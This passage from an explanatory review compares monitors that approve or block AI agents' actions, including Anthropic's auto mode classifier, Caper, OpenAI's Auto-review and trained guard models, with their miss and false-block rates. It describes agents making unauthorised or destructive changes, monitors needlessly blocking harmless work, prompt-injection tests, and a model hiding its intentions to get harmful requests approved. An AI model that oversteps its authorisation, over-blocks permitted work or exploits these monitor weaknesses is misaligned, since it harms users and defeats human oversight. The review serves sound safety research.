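The classifier checked 160 of the agent's attempted changes, of which 91 were unauthorised. It missed 64 of those 91, or 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised changes, or 32%. Auto mode allowed other changes without running the classifier, and including them raised the miss rate to 81%. A language model with access to the correct answers labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

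Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Their results are better evidence of how the classifier handles the hardest consent questions than of how often it fails in ordinary work. Some errors may also have come from missing command output, which might have shown who owned a job.

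When the request involved a more important system, such as a live service instead of a test version, auto mode became stricter but not much better at telling authorised from unauthorised changes. The miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the rate of needless blocks rose from 9% to 35%.

### People and the classifier compared

In August 2026, Anthropic started making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work while approving or rejecting the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

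The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so combining their decisions would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less careful as they worked, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

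The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they did little to test the classifier's main weakness, which is judging whether the user has consented. The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier beats a person who approves requests out of habit, but it does not show that it beats a careful engineer.

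Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

In a two-week test described in the same article, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

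Some of these attacks came from a separate test set that Anthropic never received. On that set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate there was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. But the same company made both sets, so the test is weaker evidence about entirely different kinds of danger. The attacks were also more malicious than ordinary overeager behaviour, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

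According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and one popular code editor now start in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Checking what a command does

The text of a command may not reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines its own clean-up routine. A classifier that receives only the command cannot tell these cases apart, just as the maze filter could not detect a block missing from its latent state.

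The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container after saving a copy of the container's state. A language model receives a short report of which files changed and whether the command read passwords or tried to use the network. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that would also destroy a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

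| What approved the commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Language model with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Same model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Same model with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Making the approver more suspicious prevented harm but also made it block most of the harmless counterparts to the harmful actions. Predicting an action's effects reduced harm further but didn't reduce needless blocks, because the predictions left the approver uncertain. Observing the effects was the only method that kept both harm and needless blocks low.

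The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these are not error rates for Anthropic's product. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept the same models, the harm rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

This approach works only for actions that the system can undo. Restoring a saved state cannot recall data that has left the computer, so Caper disables network access during the trial run. Robots can rarely use this approach because they cannot undo physical damage, such as a broken glass, to test whether another movement would have been safer.

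### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that normally limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Actions that go beyond these limits need approval. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives or refuses that approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

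- 9,280 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Much of the protection comes from the sandbox, which limits what the unreviewed actions can do.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and commands, and relevant command output. It can also run its own read-only checks. This could help it find out details such as who owns a job, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that might mislead it. Anthropic's test results supported leaving such text out, but the tests used a different model and different actions,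 so they do not show which design is better for Codex.

As in auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction not to work around it. The system interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one retry of a refused action, although the reviewer may refuse it again.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a comparison with users' decisions, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since users sometimes approve requests carelessly. The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions. Auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic's test used real actions, so the two figures do not show which system is better.

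Trajectory Labs compared the two companies' products in a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned and described in its August article. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex ran with full access and no reviewer, and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's classifier. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

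OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands, and the reviewer checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Guard models trained on labelled actions

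Other researchers train a smaller language model to recognise dangerous actions. These guard models are more like the blockers of 2017, and their results depend more directly on what their training data covered.

In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions have serious or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or posting a public review. The researchers trained a model on some of the labels, using screenshots as input, and ran four tests to measure the share of high-risk actions it recognised.

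| Test actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New actions from the same pool of websites | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Unseen kinds of website | 22.3% | 66.8% |

The guard performed well on new websites of familiar kinds. But when the researchers left social media and entertainment sites out of its training, it missed a third of the high-risk actions on those sites. GPT-4o-mini, a general model that was only prompted, recognised up to 66.3% of the same actions, so training on thousands of labels gave almost no advantage in detecting high-risk actions on unseen kinds of website. The trained guard was much better at sorting actions into the three categories, with an overall accuracy of 75%, compared with 46% for the GPT-4o-mini version that recognised the most high-risk actions.

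These labels describe an action's consequences, regardless of whether the user authorised it. Sending an email counts as high-risk even if the user asked for it, so the guard pauses the agent and leaves the decision to the user. This avoids the hardest part of auto mode's task, judging authorisation, but it brings back the frequent requests that people approve without reading.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate training data. The researchers started with a simulated run in which an agent takes an unsafe action at a known step. They kept everything before that step the same and generated one version in which the agent refuses and another in which it finds a safe alternative. They also generated a harmless run with the same tools, so the guard could not succeed by treating particular tools as dangerous, a rule that would otherwise fit much of the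 data.

To test performance on unfamiliar risks, the researchers trained one version on only two of eight sources of risk: malicious requests from the user and planted instructions. Its accuracy on the other six was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the original model. Leaving out six sources lowered accuracy on them by only about two percentage points, which is encouraging, though even the fully trained version misjudged almost one run in four. However, the training data followed the same list of risks and tools as the test, so the unseen cases may still have resembled the training cases. The test also used completed runs, which are easier to judge than a proposed action whose results are still unknown.

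Trained guards also make very different errors. In the same paper, AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard recognised 74.7% of unsafe cases and 94.4% of safe ones. StepGuard's training gives more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the guard currently classifies less accurately. Compared with standard training, this raised the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed in one benchmark from 85.3% to 90.7%, but the share of attacks that succeeded also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

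*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared how well a trained classifier and a prompted one decided which permissions an agent needed for a task. The trained classifier, based on RoBERTa-large, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for the prompted classifier, a Claude Haiku model. But at most settings the trained classifier left less risk from unnecessary permissions. The prompted model was better only when users wanted more than 84% of tasks to run without human help.

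Both kinds of classifier can do well on ordinary actions and still have weaknesses. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guards for agents that operate a computer. One model made no errors on standard actions, but on runs with added risks, the best score was 0.48 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

An action may be dangerous only because of what came before it. Sending a file is usually harmless, but not if the agent has just copied a password into it. *BraveGuard* (2026) therefore trains guards on labels for complete runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a world model, as latent safety filters do, to estimate both the immediate danger of a proposed action and the risk that has built up over the run.

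*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that most guards check only for forbidden actions. They can therefore miss it when an agent skips a required step. For example, an agent might copy customer records for a test and never delete the copy. A guard that checks one proposed action at a time has nothing to block, because the harm comes from the agent's failure to delete the copy.
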